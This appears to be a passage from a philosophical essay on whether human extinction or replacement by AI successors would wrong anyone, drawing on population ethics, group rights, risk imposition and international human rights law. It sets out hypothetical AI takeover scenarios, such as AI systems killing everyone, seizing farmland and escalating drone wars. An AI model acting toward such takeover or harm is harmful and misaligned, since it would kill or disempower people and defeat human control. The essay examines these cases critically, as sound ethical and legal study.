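Jeff McMahan thinks people never born matter more than this. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, examines a 2024 paper in which McMahan calls extinction the worst of all practically possible outcomes and tries to explain why. McMahan uses Jonathan Glover's example of a pill that makes everyone alive as well off as possible but also infertile. In Roberts's figures, if everyone takes the pill, existing people each have a well-being of 10 and nobody comes after them. If many refuse, existing people each have 8, and a much larger number of later people each have 10.

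McMahan believes that it would be worse if everyone took the pill. Because taking it would make no existing person worse off, he thinks the explanation must refer to the people who would have lived. He concludes that they matter for their own sakes, whether or not they ever exist, and that a happy life would benefit them.

Roberts accepts all of this but says that it doesn't explain the intuition without the further claim that a loss matters equally whether or not the person exists in the outcome where they suffer it. She instead proposes the loss distinction thesis, under which a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome at some time. A child's loss counts if a car hits them, but the loss of a happy life doesn't count if the child is never conceived. On this view, people need not have children, but must do well by any they have.

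One of McMahan's counterexamples concerns a distant planet that people could populate. Many of its inhabitants would have good lives, and a much smaller number would have lives worse than no life at all. If only the bad lives count, it seems wrong to settle the planet, which is hard to believe. Roberts answers that settling it gives each prospective person a high chance of a good life and a low chance of a bad one. A parent may take a similar gamble for an existing child whose life would otherwise have no value, so people may take it for the planet's future inhabitants too.

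That answer shows only that settling the planet is permissible, while McMahan thinks it is required. Roberts also accepts that the settled planet ranks below the empty one, because the wretched lives count against it and the happy ones don't make up for them. Any long human future would contain some wretched lives, so by the same ranking it would seem worse than a painless extinction, even though we could permissibly choose it.

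McMahan acknowledges that his view also faces a difficulty. If the reason to create a happy person is weak, the reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many people believe, but if it is strong, people have a duty to have children much more often than most would accept.

People seem to ignore the unborn in some decisions. John Broome observed that when officials work out whether a safer road is worth its cost, they count the lives it will save but not the well-being of the descendants that the people it saves will have. Johann Frick takes this as evidence that adding happy people is neither good nor bad in itself. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that officials may leave the descendants out only because nobody knows how their lives will go. They point out that we do count future people when we can foresee the effect on them, as with research to prevent inherited disabilities.

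McMahan's explanation would give a much clearer reason to object to an empty planet than to one full of happy machines. Suppose that after everyone has taken Glover's pill, artificial people come into existence with a well-being of 20 each. If possible people matter for their own sakes, so do these artificial people, and the world with the pill may now be the better one.

### Humanity as a right-holder

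The other possible complainant is humanity as a group. Political philosophers, following Peter Jones, distinguish two ways a group can have a right. On the corporate view, the group itself holds the right, as a university, rather than its students or lecturers, owns its library. This requires the group to have interests that aren't just its members' interests added together. For example, closing a university might be bad for the university even if every current member was paid enough to benefit.

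On the collective view, the members hold the right jointly. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that they do so when their shared interests in a public good together justify imposing a duty on others, though no single member's interest would. For example, the wishes of half a million Welsh speakers for Welsh-language schools might oblige a government to build them, even if one speaker's wish would not.

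Humanity could have a corporate right not to go extinct only if it had an interest of its own in surviving. Some writers on extinction seem to assume that it does. Finneron-Burns quotes Toby Ord's description of humanity as "something greater than ourselves", which could continue even after every person now alive had died. She compares it to a forest, which outlasts its trees as long as new ones keep growing. In response to Ord's references to "our" potential, she remarks that her own future will probably last about 43 years and is unlikely to include a scientific discovery. She adds that what is good for humanity may be bad for people. For example, cutting carbon emissions might prolong the species by thousands of years while making everyone alive worse off.

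Humanity does seem to have an interest in surviving that isn't reducible to its members' interests, but that may not be enough to give it a claim. Drought is bad for a forest, yet few people think that someone who diverts a river wrongs the forest itself, in addition to the people and animals that depend on it. Unlike a university, which also has no feelings but has statutes and officers who can act in its name, humanity has nobody who could make or waive a claim, or accept an apology, on its behalf.

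It is also unclear who belongs to the group. On Ord's and Bostrom's wide definitions, the group could survive the massacre in case 1, and a right that the massacre doesn't violate is of little use to the victims. On Finneron-Burns's definition, the group would not survive, but the claim then depends on a disputed definition.

A people's right to self-determination is a more promising comparison. If a foreign power annexes a country, harms no one and makes everyone richer, the inhabitants can still complain that outsiders now govern them. Humanity has so far had no outsiders to hold such a right against, but an AI that took over would be one. The right would give people a complaint about losing control of their world in case 3, even before anyone went hungry. But it wouldn't forbid them from choosing to end their existence as a people. East Germany's parliament voted in 1990 to join the Federal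 Republic, and few would say this violated East Germans' right to self-determination. That vote left the minority their basic rights, however, which a binding vote for extinction would not.

Destroying a culture also wrongs a group, even if nobody dies. If a government took a small people's children away to boarding schools and punished them for speaking their own language, the language would be dead after two generations, although every child had survived. Raphael Lemkin, who coined the word "genocide" in 1944, thought that attacks on a group's culture were part of the crime, though the law came to protect groups more narrowly. The death of a language is a loss to the world, but it also wrongs the people whose language it was. If a conqueror killed all the speakers and then taught his clerks to write poetry in their language, the poetry would hardly make up for killing them. Similarly, machines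 that killed everyone would hardly make up for it by continuing to perform Shakespeare.

Raz's account explains both wrongs through the living members, who lose their self-government or the chance to bring up children in their own language. A human right to self-determination would work the same way and give people another complaint in cases 1, 2 and 3.

In case 5 it would give them none, because every member has agreed. A right against that kind of extinction would require humanity's own members to have children, and the duty would fall on women who don't want to be pregnant. In her thesis, Finneron-Burns argues that anyone who didn't want a child could reasonably reject such a duty, given what pregnancy and childbirth involve and the loss of control over their lives. She thinks parents might have a duty to conceive a child who could donate bone marrow to a sick sibling, but the reason would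 come from the sibling, who already exists.

### Reasons that need no right

Humanity's survival may matter even if its end would wrong nobody. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Johann Frick argues that we have moral reasons to sustain humanity because it has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. He rejects the argument that survival is good because it adds happy lives, since this would make a long history no better than one in which the same trillions of people all lived at once and then died out. Valuing a thing often means protecting it rather than making more of it, as with a great monument. Because people die, protecting humanity requires some new people, but not as many as possible. Frick takes no position on how strong these reasons are or exactly what they give us reason to do.

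AI successors might have everything that Frick singles out as special about humanity, including complex language, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, science and a sense of history. Finneron-Burns describes Frick's example of a world where people continue to exist, but each generation starts from scratch, unaware of any earlier one. Frick says that the species would survive but much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost. Machines that read Homer and remembered who built them would, in this respect, continue humanity better than those people would.

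On the other hand, Mogensen groups Frick with philosophers who emphasise conserving valuable things that already exist, and a substitute doesn't conserve the original. A museum that burns a Vermeer and hangs a better painting in its place has still destroyed a Vermeer. Whether the heirs would satisfy Frick's view therefore depends on whether they are a new stage of humanity or a replacement for it, and knowing their abilities isn't enough to tell which.

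Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020) that even a unanimous decision to go extinct would wrong our forebears who gave up life, limb or livelihood for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. They call the underlying principle the Unfinished Business Account, and restate it in *Do We Owe the Past a Future* (2022). It applies when someone goes beyond her duty, at great cost to herself, because she reasonably judges that this will enable others to achieve a greater good. Anyone who then fails to promote that good wrongs her, even though the failure leaves her no worse off.

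Finneron-Burns (2021) objects in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice, and that the argument assumes without support that people benefit from coming into existence. Suppose a doctor died in 1900 while testing a vaccine on herself, and the vaccine has since protected four generations. If people now stop having children, it is hard to say whether they have squandered her sacrifice or whether it succeeded long ago. It seems squandered only if she was owed further generations to protect, and it is doubtful that a sacrifice nobody asked for could oblige people 120 years later to have children.

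Whether machines could inherit the benefits of a sacrifice depends on what it was for. Machines would have no use for a vaccine. A printer who went to prison for publishing banned astronomy might be content with artificial readers, but soldiers who died so that their grandchildren could live in freedom would hardly accept machines in their grandchildren's place. Jonathan Bennett suggested that an early extinction would be unfortunate because humanity would leave important business unfinished, an idea Knutzen develops in *Unfinished Business*. Whether machines could finish that business also depends on what it is. They could complete a proof that people had begun, but they couldn't reconcile two hostile nations that no longer existed.

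Samuel Scheffler begins with what living people care about. In his lectures *The Afterlife* (2012), "afterlife" means the survival of other people after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine learning that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Blumenthal-Barby explains in *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* that Scheffler conjectures we would stop valuing much of what we do if no one survived us, including medical research, political activism, protecting the environment and having children. In *Death and the Afterlife*, an extract in Boston Review, Scheffler concludes that in one specific sense humanity's survival matters more to us than our own. Cholbi (2015) notes that this implies we value more than our own experiences, since we won't be there to see what happens.

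If Scheffler is right, living people have a serious complaint against anyone who deprives them of a human future. Because the complaint belongs to living people, it fits within Finneron-Burns's fourth reason and needs no right held by the species or the unborn. Artificial heirs would lessen the complaint more for some people than for others. A composer might be glad of an artificial audience, but a cancer researcher would have nobody left to cure. Someone who regards AI systems as humanity's children, as Richard Sutton encourages people to do, might lose very little, while someone who sees them as strangers might lose much more.

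Two other philosophers trace the importance of survival to particular people's attachments. In *On becoming extinct* (2002), Lenman argues that from an impersonal point of view it doesn't matter when humanity disappears, but he thinks it reasonable to want successors who will think about us and our work, provided the wish isn't excessive. Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations, and that impartial reasons will probably come to favour a quicker end. On either view, a last generation might have little reason to continue the species if it wanted its machines to have the Earth, but would have a strong reason if it wanted grandchildren.

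## Who would be responsible, and what human rights law says

If AI systems killed everyone, the people who built them may have violated the victims' rights, even if the systems themselves could not. An asteroid that hit the Earth by chance and killed everyone would be a disaster, but it would violate nobody's rights, because an asteroid has no duties. AI systems may be like asteroids in this respect, but they are built by people, who do have duties. Suppose a mining company tows an asteroid into orbit around the Earth to extract its platinum, and the asteroid falls and kills everyone. The company may have wronged everyone who died, and so may the government that licensed it.

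### Whether an AI system could violate rights

Only a moral agent can owe duties, so only a moral agent can violate rights. On the usual view, a moral agent must be able to recognise moral reasons, such as the fact that a person wants to live, and to guide its conduct by them. Some philosophers add that it must be conscious or capable of guilt, because they see little point in blaming something that can't feel blame.

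Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders set a lower standard in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They argue that a system without a mind can be a moral agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can learn to change its own rules. People could hold such a system accountable by correcting it or switching it off, but it would not deserve blame. This standard may help people decide which systems to switch off, but it is less useful for questions about rights, because a thermostat that learned its owner's habits might meet it, and few people would say that the thermostat had duties to its owner.

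A system that talks well about morality may still fail the stricter test. A language model can explain why murder is wrong because it has trained on many people's explanations. Its conduct would be better evidence that it passes, for example if it refused to poison a reservoir even though its training had rewarded poisoning and nobody would find out. Psychopaths pose a similar problem. They can state moral rules, but philosophers disagree about whether someone unmoved by other people's suffering grasps the reasons behind those rules.

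Both answers are awkward for supporters of artificial successors. Faggella hopes for a "worthy" successor with kinds of moral value that people can't imagine. Such a being would presumably understand that people have a claim not to be killed, so it would violate their rights by killing them, just as a human murderer would. An AI that couldn't understand this wouldn't violate anyone's rights by killing them, but it would be much harder to call worthy.

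If AI systems can owe duties, people may owe them duties too. Livingston and Risse (2019), in *The Future Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Humans and Human Rights*, ask what machines would owe humans and what humans would owe superintelligent machines. A being can have rights without owing duties, as babies do, so an AI might be entitled to protection even if nobody could blame it for killing.

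### Makers and governments

Even if the AI were a moral agent, the people who made it could share the responsibility. Someone who hires an assassin shares the guilt for the murder. Most developers would be more like someone who gives a gun to a violent relative, knowing the danger but hoping no one gets hurt. Sutton's comparison of AI with a child doesn't excuse them, because parents who gave a gun to a violent son would share the blame even if he were an adult.

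Even if the AI is not a moral agent, its makers can still be responsible for what it does. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" that arises because machines that learn may behave in ways their makers could neither predict nor control, and it seems unfair to blame people for what they couldn't control. But the makers do control whether to release a machine they can't predict. Similarly, a zookeeper who opens a tiger's cage is responsible for the attack that follows, even without knowing whom the tiger would attack.

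Critch and Tsimerman classify AI-caused killings of all or almost all humans by who intends to kill: nobody, a state, another institution, an individual or small group, or the AI itself. They count a catastrophe as intentional if it results from an intention to kill only some people. In their scenario for states, governments program drone fleets to attack automatically when an enemy crosses a line, each counterattack triggers another, and the war kills almost everyone. The leaders did not intend that outcome, but they chose the lines and gave up the power to call off the attack. In the scenario for institutions, a robotics company is clearly guilty: it makes a vaccine for its own staff and then releases a lethal pathogen.

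Responsibility is hardest to assign when nobody intends to kill, for example when firms gradually turn farmland over to solar panels. But people can also be blamed for the risks they take, as we blame a drunk driver who kills a pedestrian without intending to.

### Whether imposing a risk infringes a right

If a company releases an AI that might kill everyone, and nothing goes wrong, it is unclear whether the company has infringed anyone's rights. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asked how low the probability of a rights-violating harm can be for imposing that risk to still violate the right, and found no easy answer.

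Sceptics think only actual harm counts, not the risk of it. If someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping man, the gun doesn't fire, and the man never finds out, the player has behaved appallingly, but sceptics say the sleeper has lost nothing. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry has similarly argued that a risk of harm is not itself a harm. Sceptics can add that if every risk infringed a right, drivers would infringe the rights of every pedestrian they passed.

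In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997), David McCarthy argues that we have a right that others not impose risks of harm on us. This view is easier to accept if we distinguish infringing a right from violating it. A right against a tiny risk can be very weak, so an ordinary reason for driving is enough to justify infringing it, but no ordinary reason would justify Russian roulette.

McCarthy still has to explain what the sleeper loses. In *Imposing Risk* (2017), John Oberdiek answers that the sleeper loses some autonomy, the freedom to shape his own life from a range of acceptable options. Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying a trap. If someone hides a trap on one of the paths across a field, a walker who takes another path is unhurt but had one fewer safe way to cross. This explanation suits extinction risk particularly well, because people who live near a chemical plant may be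 able to move away, but nobody could move away from an AI that threatened the whole planet.

Rahul Kumar reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism in *Risking and Wronging* (2015). He holds that exposing someone to a risk can wrong her even if no harm follows, because we owe it to one another to give proper weight to each other's interests when deciding what to do. On this view, the company may still have failed to treat people as it should, even if it was lucky and no harm followed.

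### A 1% chance of killing eight billion people

If the AI had a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people and a 99% chance of killing nobody, the expected number of deaths would be 80 million, roughly as many as died in the Second World War. But each person would face only a 1% risk, which is still high by everyday standards. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, so the average person's yearly risk of dying in one is about 1 in 6,700.

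Contractualists can't simply cite the 80 million, because their theory doesn't let them add up different people's complaints. They also disagree about how to treat risk. *Ex ante* contractualists, such as Johann Frick in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), consider each person's prospects before the act. Everyone can complain of a 1% chance of death, which is a much weaker complaint than one about certain death. *Ex post* contractualists consider how people might end up. If the gamble fails, each victim can complain of having been killed, however unlikely that outcome was.

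Taken literally, the *ex post* view forbids far too much. It would forbid flying, because an aeroplane might crash into a house, and the person inside would have a stronger complaint than any passenger who had to take the train. Some *ex post* contractualists therefore reduce the strength of the complaint according to the chance that anyone will suffer the harm. If eight billion people each faced a separate 1% risk, someone would almost certainly die, so the complaint would keep almost its full strength. In the AI case either everyone dies or nobody does, so the chance that anyone will die is only 1%, and the reduced complaint is no stronger than the *ex ante* one.

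This result is odd because the separate risks and the shared risk have the same expected number of deaths, and only the shared risk could end humanity, yet the reduced *ex post* view is more lenient toward the shared risk. A contractualist could respond that the end of humanity is bad for reasons outside the theory, or that each victim loses more when nobody survives to continue their work.

Benefits to the people put at risk can change the *ex ante* verdict. Suppose a woman of 20 can expect to live another 60 years. A 1% risk of immediate death shortens her life by 0.6 years on average, or about seven months. If the AI works, it will also bring medicines that add two years to her life, or 1.98 years after allowing for the 1% chance that she dies first. She gains almost 1.4 years overall, so it is hard for her to reject the gamble on the basis of her own life expectancy. A woman of the same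 age in a village with no clinic, who will never receive the medicines, loses seven months and gains nothing, so she can reject the gamble even though the first woman benefits from it.

The comparison also depends on the alternatives. If ten more years of research would cut the risk from 1% to 0.1%, the first woman might still get most of her gain with much less danger. But someone who will die of cancer during those ten years has a serious complaint against waiting. That complaint also counts on the literal *ex post* view, because dying of a disease that the AI would have cured is as great a loss as dying because of the AI.

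If people have a right not to be put at risk, their consent matters even when the risk brings benefits, just as a competent patient may refuse an operation that would probably lengthen her life. But governments can fairly settle some risks by law, without asking each person, when the risks are small and the benefits are widely shared, as they do with flight paths over houses. An extinction risk is much larger, and it extends to billions of people who can't vote in the country that takes it.

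None of these defences helps someone who runs the risk for the sake of artificial successors. If the project succeeds by replacing people, the successors get the benefits, while the people who bore the risk get none and still have their complaint.

### How large the risk is, and whether people have accepted it

Some developers give probabilities far above 1%. At an Axios event in September 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI at 25%. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds AI systems, told the podcaster Joe Rogan in February 2025 that there was perhaps a 20% chance of annihilation. Amodei's phrase covers more than extinction, and both figures are personal guesses. They still matter for responsibility, because someone who has publicly stated a risk can't later say that nobody could have foreseen it.

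Researchers' answers are lower on average but inconsistent. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a journal in 2025. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10% in another group, which was asked about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. A narrower outcome can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the wording evidently had a large effect. The answers also predate three years of rapid progress.

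Much of the disagreement is about what will happen rather than what would be right. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments in interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. They paired 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and classed 82% of the pairs from different speakers as contradictory. The disagreements came mainly from differing forecasts and differing claims about cause and effect. For example, the AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects people to develop countermeasures to dangerous AI, as they have for earlier technologies, while Yampolskiy thinks there would be no second chance after a failure. Guests on one podcast can't represent everyone who works on AI, and supporters of succession might well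 disagree with both men about values.

There is little sign that the public has accepted the risk. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI scientists. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the institute released at the same time, 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development.

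The institute has a stake in the result, and its 64% combines people who want a delay with people who want a permanent ban. American adults are also only about 3% of the world's population. But a developer who claimed that people had tacitly accepted the danger, as they arguably have with cars, would need evidence of acceptance, and this poll is evidence against it.

### The right to life in international law

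The main legal text is the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966). Under Article 6, every human being has an inherent right to life, the law must protect it, and no one may be "arbitrarily deprived of his life". Governments can't suspend the article even in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. Other articles bear on extinction without killing. Article 23 recognises the right to marry and found a family, which helps protect against forced sterilisation. Article 1 says that nobody may deprive a people of its own means of subsistence, and machines taking the farmland in case 3 comes close to doing that.

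The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of 18 independent experts, monitors the treaty. Its general comments aren't binding, but they are influential interpretations. *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018, covers three points that matter for replacement.

One issue is whether the killing could be justified. The right to life is not absolute, since people may kill in self-defence, but the Committee permits intentional killing only when strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat. Killing people for the sake of future machines' happiness would not protect anyone from such a threat, so that happiness could not justify case 1 in law.

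Another is risk. The Committee says that states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private companies, and may violate Article 6 even if nobody dies. It cites the case of Rodger Chongwe, a Zambian opposition politician whom police shot and wounded in 1997, in which it found a violation even though he survived. Here the law is closer to McCarthy than to the sceptics. But the duty is one of due diligence, which requires states to take reasonable measures that don't impose disproportionate burdens on them. The Committee sets no probability above which a threat counts, so a government could argue that extinction by AI is too speculative to count, and an opponent could quote the developers' own figures in reply.

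People who tried to enforce such a duty might not have their complaints heard. In *E.W. et al. v. The Netherlands* (1993), more than 6,000 Dutch citizens complained about preparations to station nuclear-armed cruise missiles in their country. The UN Human Rights Committee rejected the complaint because the preparations had neither violated their rights nor created an imminent prospect of a violation. Complaints about a future AI could be rejected for the same reason until it was too late to help the people who made them.

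Most people live outside the countries where the leading AI companies are based. The Committee says that states must regulate activities on their territory, including companies' activities, that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the right to life of people abroad. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) notes that this arguably goes further than the usual test of whether a state has power over the person. Under the Committee's approach, it is enough for the state to have power over the person's enjoyment of the right. The United States, which is a party to the Covenant, has long maintained that its obligations don't extend beyond its territory. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it.

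The Committee is stricter about weapons. It says that states should not develop autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgment unless their use has been shown to conform with the right to life. It considers the use of weapons of mass destruction incompatible with that right because they kill indiscriminately and on a catastrophic scale. An AI that killed everyone would kill in the same way, but a civilian system is not a weapon merely because it might get out of control. A state could therefore have to prove that a military drone is safe before using it, while a far more dangerous commercial system would be subject only to the general duty of due diligence.

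### Why the Genocide Convention fits badly

Killing all of humanity may not legally count as genocide, because the Genocide Convention, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, requires the aim of destroying all or part of "a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, as such". The convention covers acts that match several routes to extinction, including killing members of the group, deliberately imposing living conditions calculated to destroy it, and imposing measures intended to prevent births. The University of Nottingham's *Imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group* shows that the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court and American federal law repeat the clause on births.

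Humanity is not one of the four kinds of group that the Genocide Convention protects. A prosecutor could argue that anyone who kills all humans also destroys every nation and religion, but the words "as such" mean that the killer must be aiming at the group itself. Someone who wiped out humanity to free resources for machines would kill every Armenian and every Buddhist, but not because they were Armenian or Buddhist. The law could then have the strange result that exterminating one nation for its land is genocide but exterminating every nation is not. If an AI caused the deaths by accident, there would be no genocidal intent.

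The crime against humanity of extermination fits better, because it doesn't depend on which group the victims belong to. Under the Rome Statute, it involves mass killing as part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population, in line with the policy of a state or organisation. Enforced sterilisation can also be a crime against humanity. But an accident would not be an attack. The International Criminal Court can try only human beings, so it could prosecute a company's director but not the company or its AI. Neither the United States nor China has joined the court, though both are parties to the Genocide Convention.

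### Future generations and the human species

UNESCO's *Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations* (1997) is the closest thing in international law to a rule against replacement. Under Article 3, present generations should strive for the "maintenance and perpetuation of humankind", and under Article 6, scientific and technological progress should not compromise the preservation of the human species. The declaration addresses individuals and private bodies as well as states. Even case 5, in which everyone freely chooses artificial heirs, seems to conflict with it.

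The declaration is not a treaty, and most of its articles set out what people "should" do. Its call to perpetuate humankind is also qualified by respect for human dignity and rights, which rules out forcing anyone to have children. The declaration therefore sets a goal for humanity without giving possible future people a claim to be conceived.

In the *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (2023), a group of human rights experts go further and say that human rights law "does not limit itself to present generations". They define future generations as those that do not yet exist but will exist. This protects people who will be born in 2150 from inheriting a ruined planet, but it doesn't obviously help people whom extinction would prevent from existing. Finneron-Burns makes the same distinction. Like the declaration, the principles do not bind states by themselves.

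The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997, a binding treaty, protects one part of the human species' future by forbidding interventions that aim to change the genome of a person's descendants. According to its explanatory notes, quoted in *germline engineering and human rights*, misuse of genetic technology might endanger "not only the individual but the species itself". Only some European states have ratified the convention, and it does not cover machines.

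### A treaty to preserve the species

In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) proposed a worldwide ban on starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or one with deliberate, inheritable genetic changes. Their draft Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species would require states to impose the ban. They argued that such techniques could be seen as crimes against humanity "of a unique sort", because they could change what humans are and so undermine the basis of human rights. They acknowledged that international law did not yet recognise the use of these techniques as a crime.

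Part of their argument was about consent. They thought no scientist or company had the moral authority to redesign humans, any more than to design a lethal virus. Only a body representing everyone on the planet should make that decision, and they saw the United Nations as the only candidate. A ban would also shift the burden of proof, because people who wanted to proceed would first have to persuade others to change the law.

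Annas and colleagues based the rest of their argument on a prediction of violence. They expected successful genetic enhancement to produce a new "posthuman" species that would probably regard ordinary people as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter. Ordinary people, in turn, might attack first to protect themselves. Because of this "predictable potential for genocide", they called species-altering experiments potential weapons of mass destruction.

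Nick Bostrom replied in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) that enhancement would more likely produce a continuous range of people than two hostile species, and that societies can use law to protect people of very different abilities. His first point is weaker when the successors are machines, since there would be no continuous range between them and humans. His second point depends on who could enforce the law once the machines were more powerful than the courts.

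Annas and colleagues discuss several other opponents. Gregory Stock thought it was human nature to want to change human nature, and that a treaty would be unenforceable because every country could profit by breaking it. Lee Silver thought parents' wishes and the market would make the technology unstoppable. John Robertson and Ronald Dworkin defended cloning as a form of reproductive freedom. This last objection is weaker against a ban on dangerous AI, because reproductive freedom doesn't extend to imposing a risk of death on other people.

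Governments never adopted the treaty. France and Germany proposed a narrower UN ban on human cloning, but on 6 November 2003 a General Assembly committee voted to suspend the talks until late 2005. The Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003) records 80 countries in favour, 79 against and 15 abstaining. In 2005 the Assembly passed a non-binding declaration against human cloning.

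The draft would not have prevented AI replacement even if governments had adopted it. It applies only to human pregnancies and other forms of gestation from human embryos, so the artificial children Shiller describes would have been legal. The argument behind the draft applies to machines only if they too would be likely to enslave or kill people. If that is the danger, a treaty could target it directly, without treating every new kind of being as a threat to human rights.

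### What binds companies

Human rights treaties place duties mainly on states. Under Article 5 of the Covenant, no group or person has a right to destroy the rights of others, so a developer couldn't use its own freedoms under the treaty to justify endangering everyone. But the article doesn't give victims a way to take the developer to court. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, say that companies should respect human rights wherever they operate, but the principles are not binding.

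Companies are bound mostly by national law. Executives who knowingly released a lethal system could face charges of manslaughter or murder under ordinary criminal law, but no court would remain after extinction to try them, so laws that apply beforehand matter more. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies that spend billions on computers. A state that followed the Committee's account of due diligence would probably need stronger powers, including the power to stop a release.

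Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, want to extend duties to AI developers and build respect for rights into AI systems. They choose negative rights, such as the right to life, because these already have wide international support and because they think it makes little sense to require every AI system to provide people with education or food. An adjudication body would decide which kinds of behaviour infringe these rights. AI systems would learn to predict its decisions and discard any plan the body would probably reject.

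This approach doesn't depend on whether AI systems are moral agents. A machine that reliably avoided killing people would protect them even if it had no moral duties to them. The approach would work best against cases 1 and 2, where any competent court would see an infringement. In case 3, a system could outbid people for farmland through thousands of purchases, and no rule would forbid any of these purchases unless the adjudicators had already decided that Locke's proviso, or something like it, was part of the law.

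## The deaths and suffering of the transition

The harm to living people would depend on how the replacement happened. An AI that killed everyone overnight would take decades of life from most people but might cause no pain. An AI that prevented births might not shorten anyone's life, but it might leave the last generation old and alone. Most of the possible harms to people alive at the time fall into six kinds.

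1. Lives cut short. The usual unit is the life-year, a year that someone would have lived but doesn't.
2. Physical pain. The total depends on how bad the pain is, how long it lasts and how many people feel it. Health economists combine length and quality of life in quality-adjusted life-years, where a year in full health counts as 1 and a year in poor health counts as less. Some of their scales give the worst conditions negative scores, because people judge them to be worse than death.
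3. Fear and grief. Psychologists measure these with questionnaires, and demographers can estimate the number of bereaved people. Ashton Verdery and colleagues estimated in 2020 that each American who died of COVID-19 left behind about nine close relatives.
4. Loss of projects. Researchers could ask people which plans they had abandoned and how much those plans had mattered to them.
5. Loss of control over one's life. There is no accepted unit for this, but one could list the major decisions that people no longer make for themselves, such as whether to have children.
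6. The condition of the last survivors. This overlaps with the other harms, and depends on the survivors' health and company and on who is left to look after them.

Nobody has an agreed rate for converting these harms into one another, and only the first lends itself to a reasonably firm calculation.

### Years of life lost

The simplest estimate of the years of life lost multiplies the number of people by the average number of years they have left. INED's *All countries*, a table from the French institute for demographic studies, gives United Nations projections for 2026 of 8.3 billion people and a life expectancy at birth of 73.8 years. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, estimates that people have 40 years left on average by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of about 73 and rounding the result. On these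 figures, if an AI killed everyone at once (case 1), people would lose 332 billion years of life (8.3 billion × 40).

Forty years is probably too low. Life expectancy at birth includes deaths in infancy, so people who survive childhood can expect to live beyond it. According to Our World in Data's *Life expectancy*, the world's 15-year-olds in 2005 could expect to live another 58.6 years, to 73.6, when life expectancy at birth was below 70. GeoRank's *Life expectancy*, a calculator based on UN life tables for 2026, gives a 30-year-old another 48 years, while subtracting 30 from life expectancy at birth would give only 43.8. If the average remaining across all ages is nearer 45 years, the loss in case 1 rises to about 374 billion life-years.

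The years of life lost per person would not necessarily fall as the world's population aged. Sanderson and Scherbov point out in *Average remaining lifetimes can increase as human populations age* that people can have more years left on average even as the median age rises, because lives are getting longer.

About 64 million people will die in 2026, at the UN's rate of 7.7 deaths per 1,000 people. Case 1 would cause about 130 times as many deaths at once, and the victims would be much younger on average than people who die today.

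The estimate changes far more if people would otherwise have lived much longer. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could provide medicine that kept everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Life expectancy would then be roughly 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007). If everyone alive would otherwise have received this medicine, killing them would take away 11.6 trillion life-years, 35 times the first estimate. Even a 10% chance of receiving it would raise the expected loss per person from 40 years to 176, and the total to about 1.5 trillion. Bostrom uses the prospect of long lives to argue that people alive today may have reason to accept a high risk from AI. But the same prospect makes their loss much greater if an AI could have given them those lives and killed them instead.

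The loss would be zero if births stopped and everyone alive lived out a normal lifespan. All 8.3 billion people would still die, an average of 83 million a year if spread over a century, but they would die when they would have died anyway. If care broke down near the end and the last 100 million people each died ten years early, the loss would be a billion life-years, about 0.3% of the loss in case 1. None of these totals includes the roughly 133 million babies a year who would have been born without the ban on births, since people who never exist have no remaining years to lose.

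Life-years measure how much people lose by dying, not how wrong it is to kill them. A 75-year-old loses fewer years than a child but may have an equally strong claim not to be killed. And anyone who agrees with Epicurus that death doesn't harm the person who dies would put this loss at zero for everyone.

### Pain, fear and the end of the world

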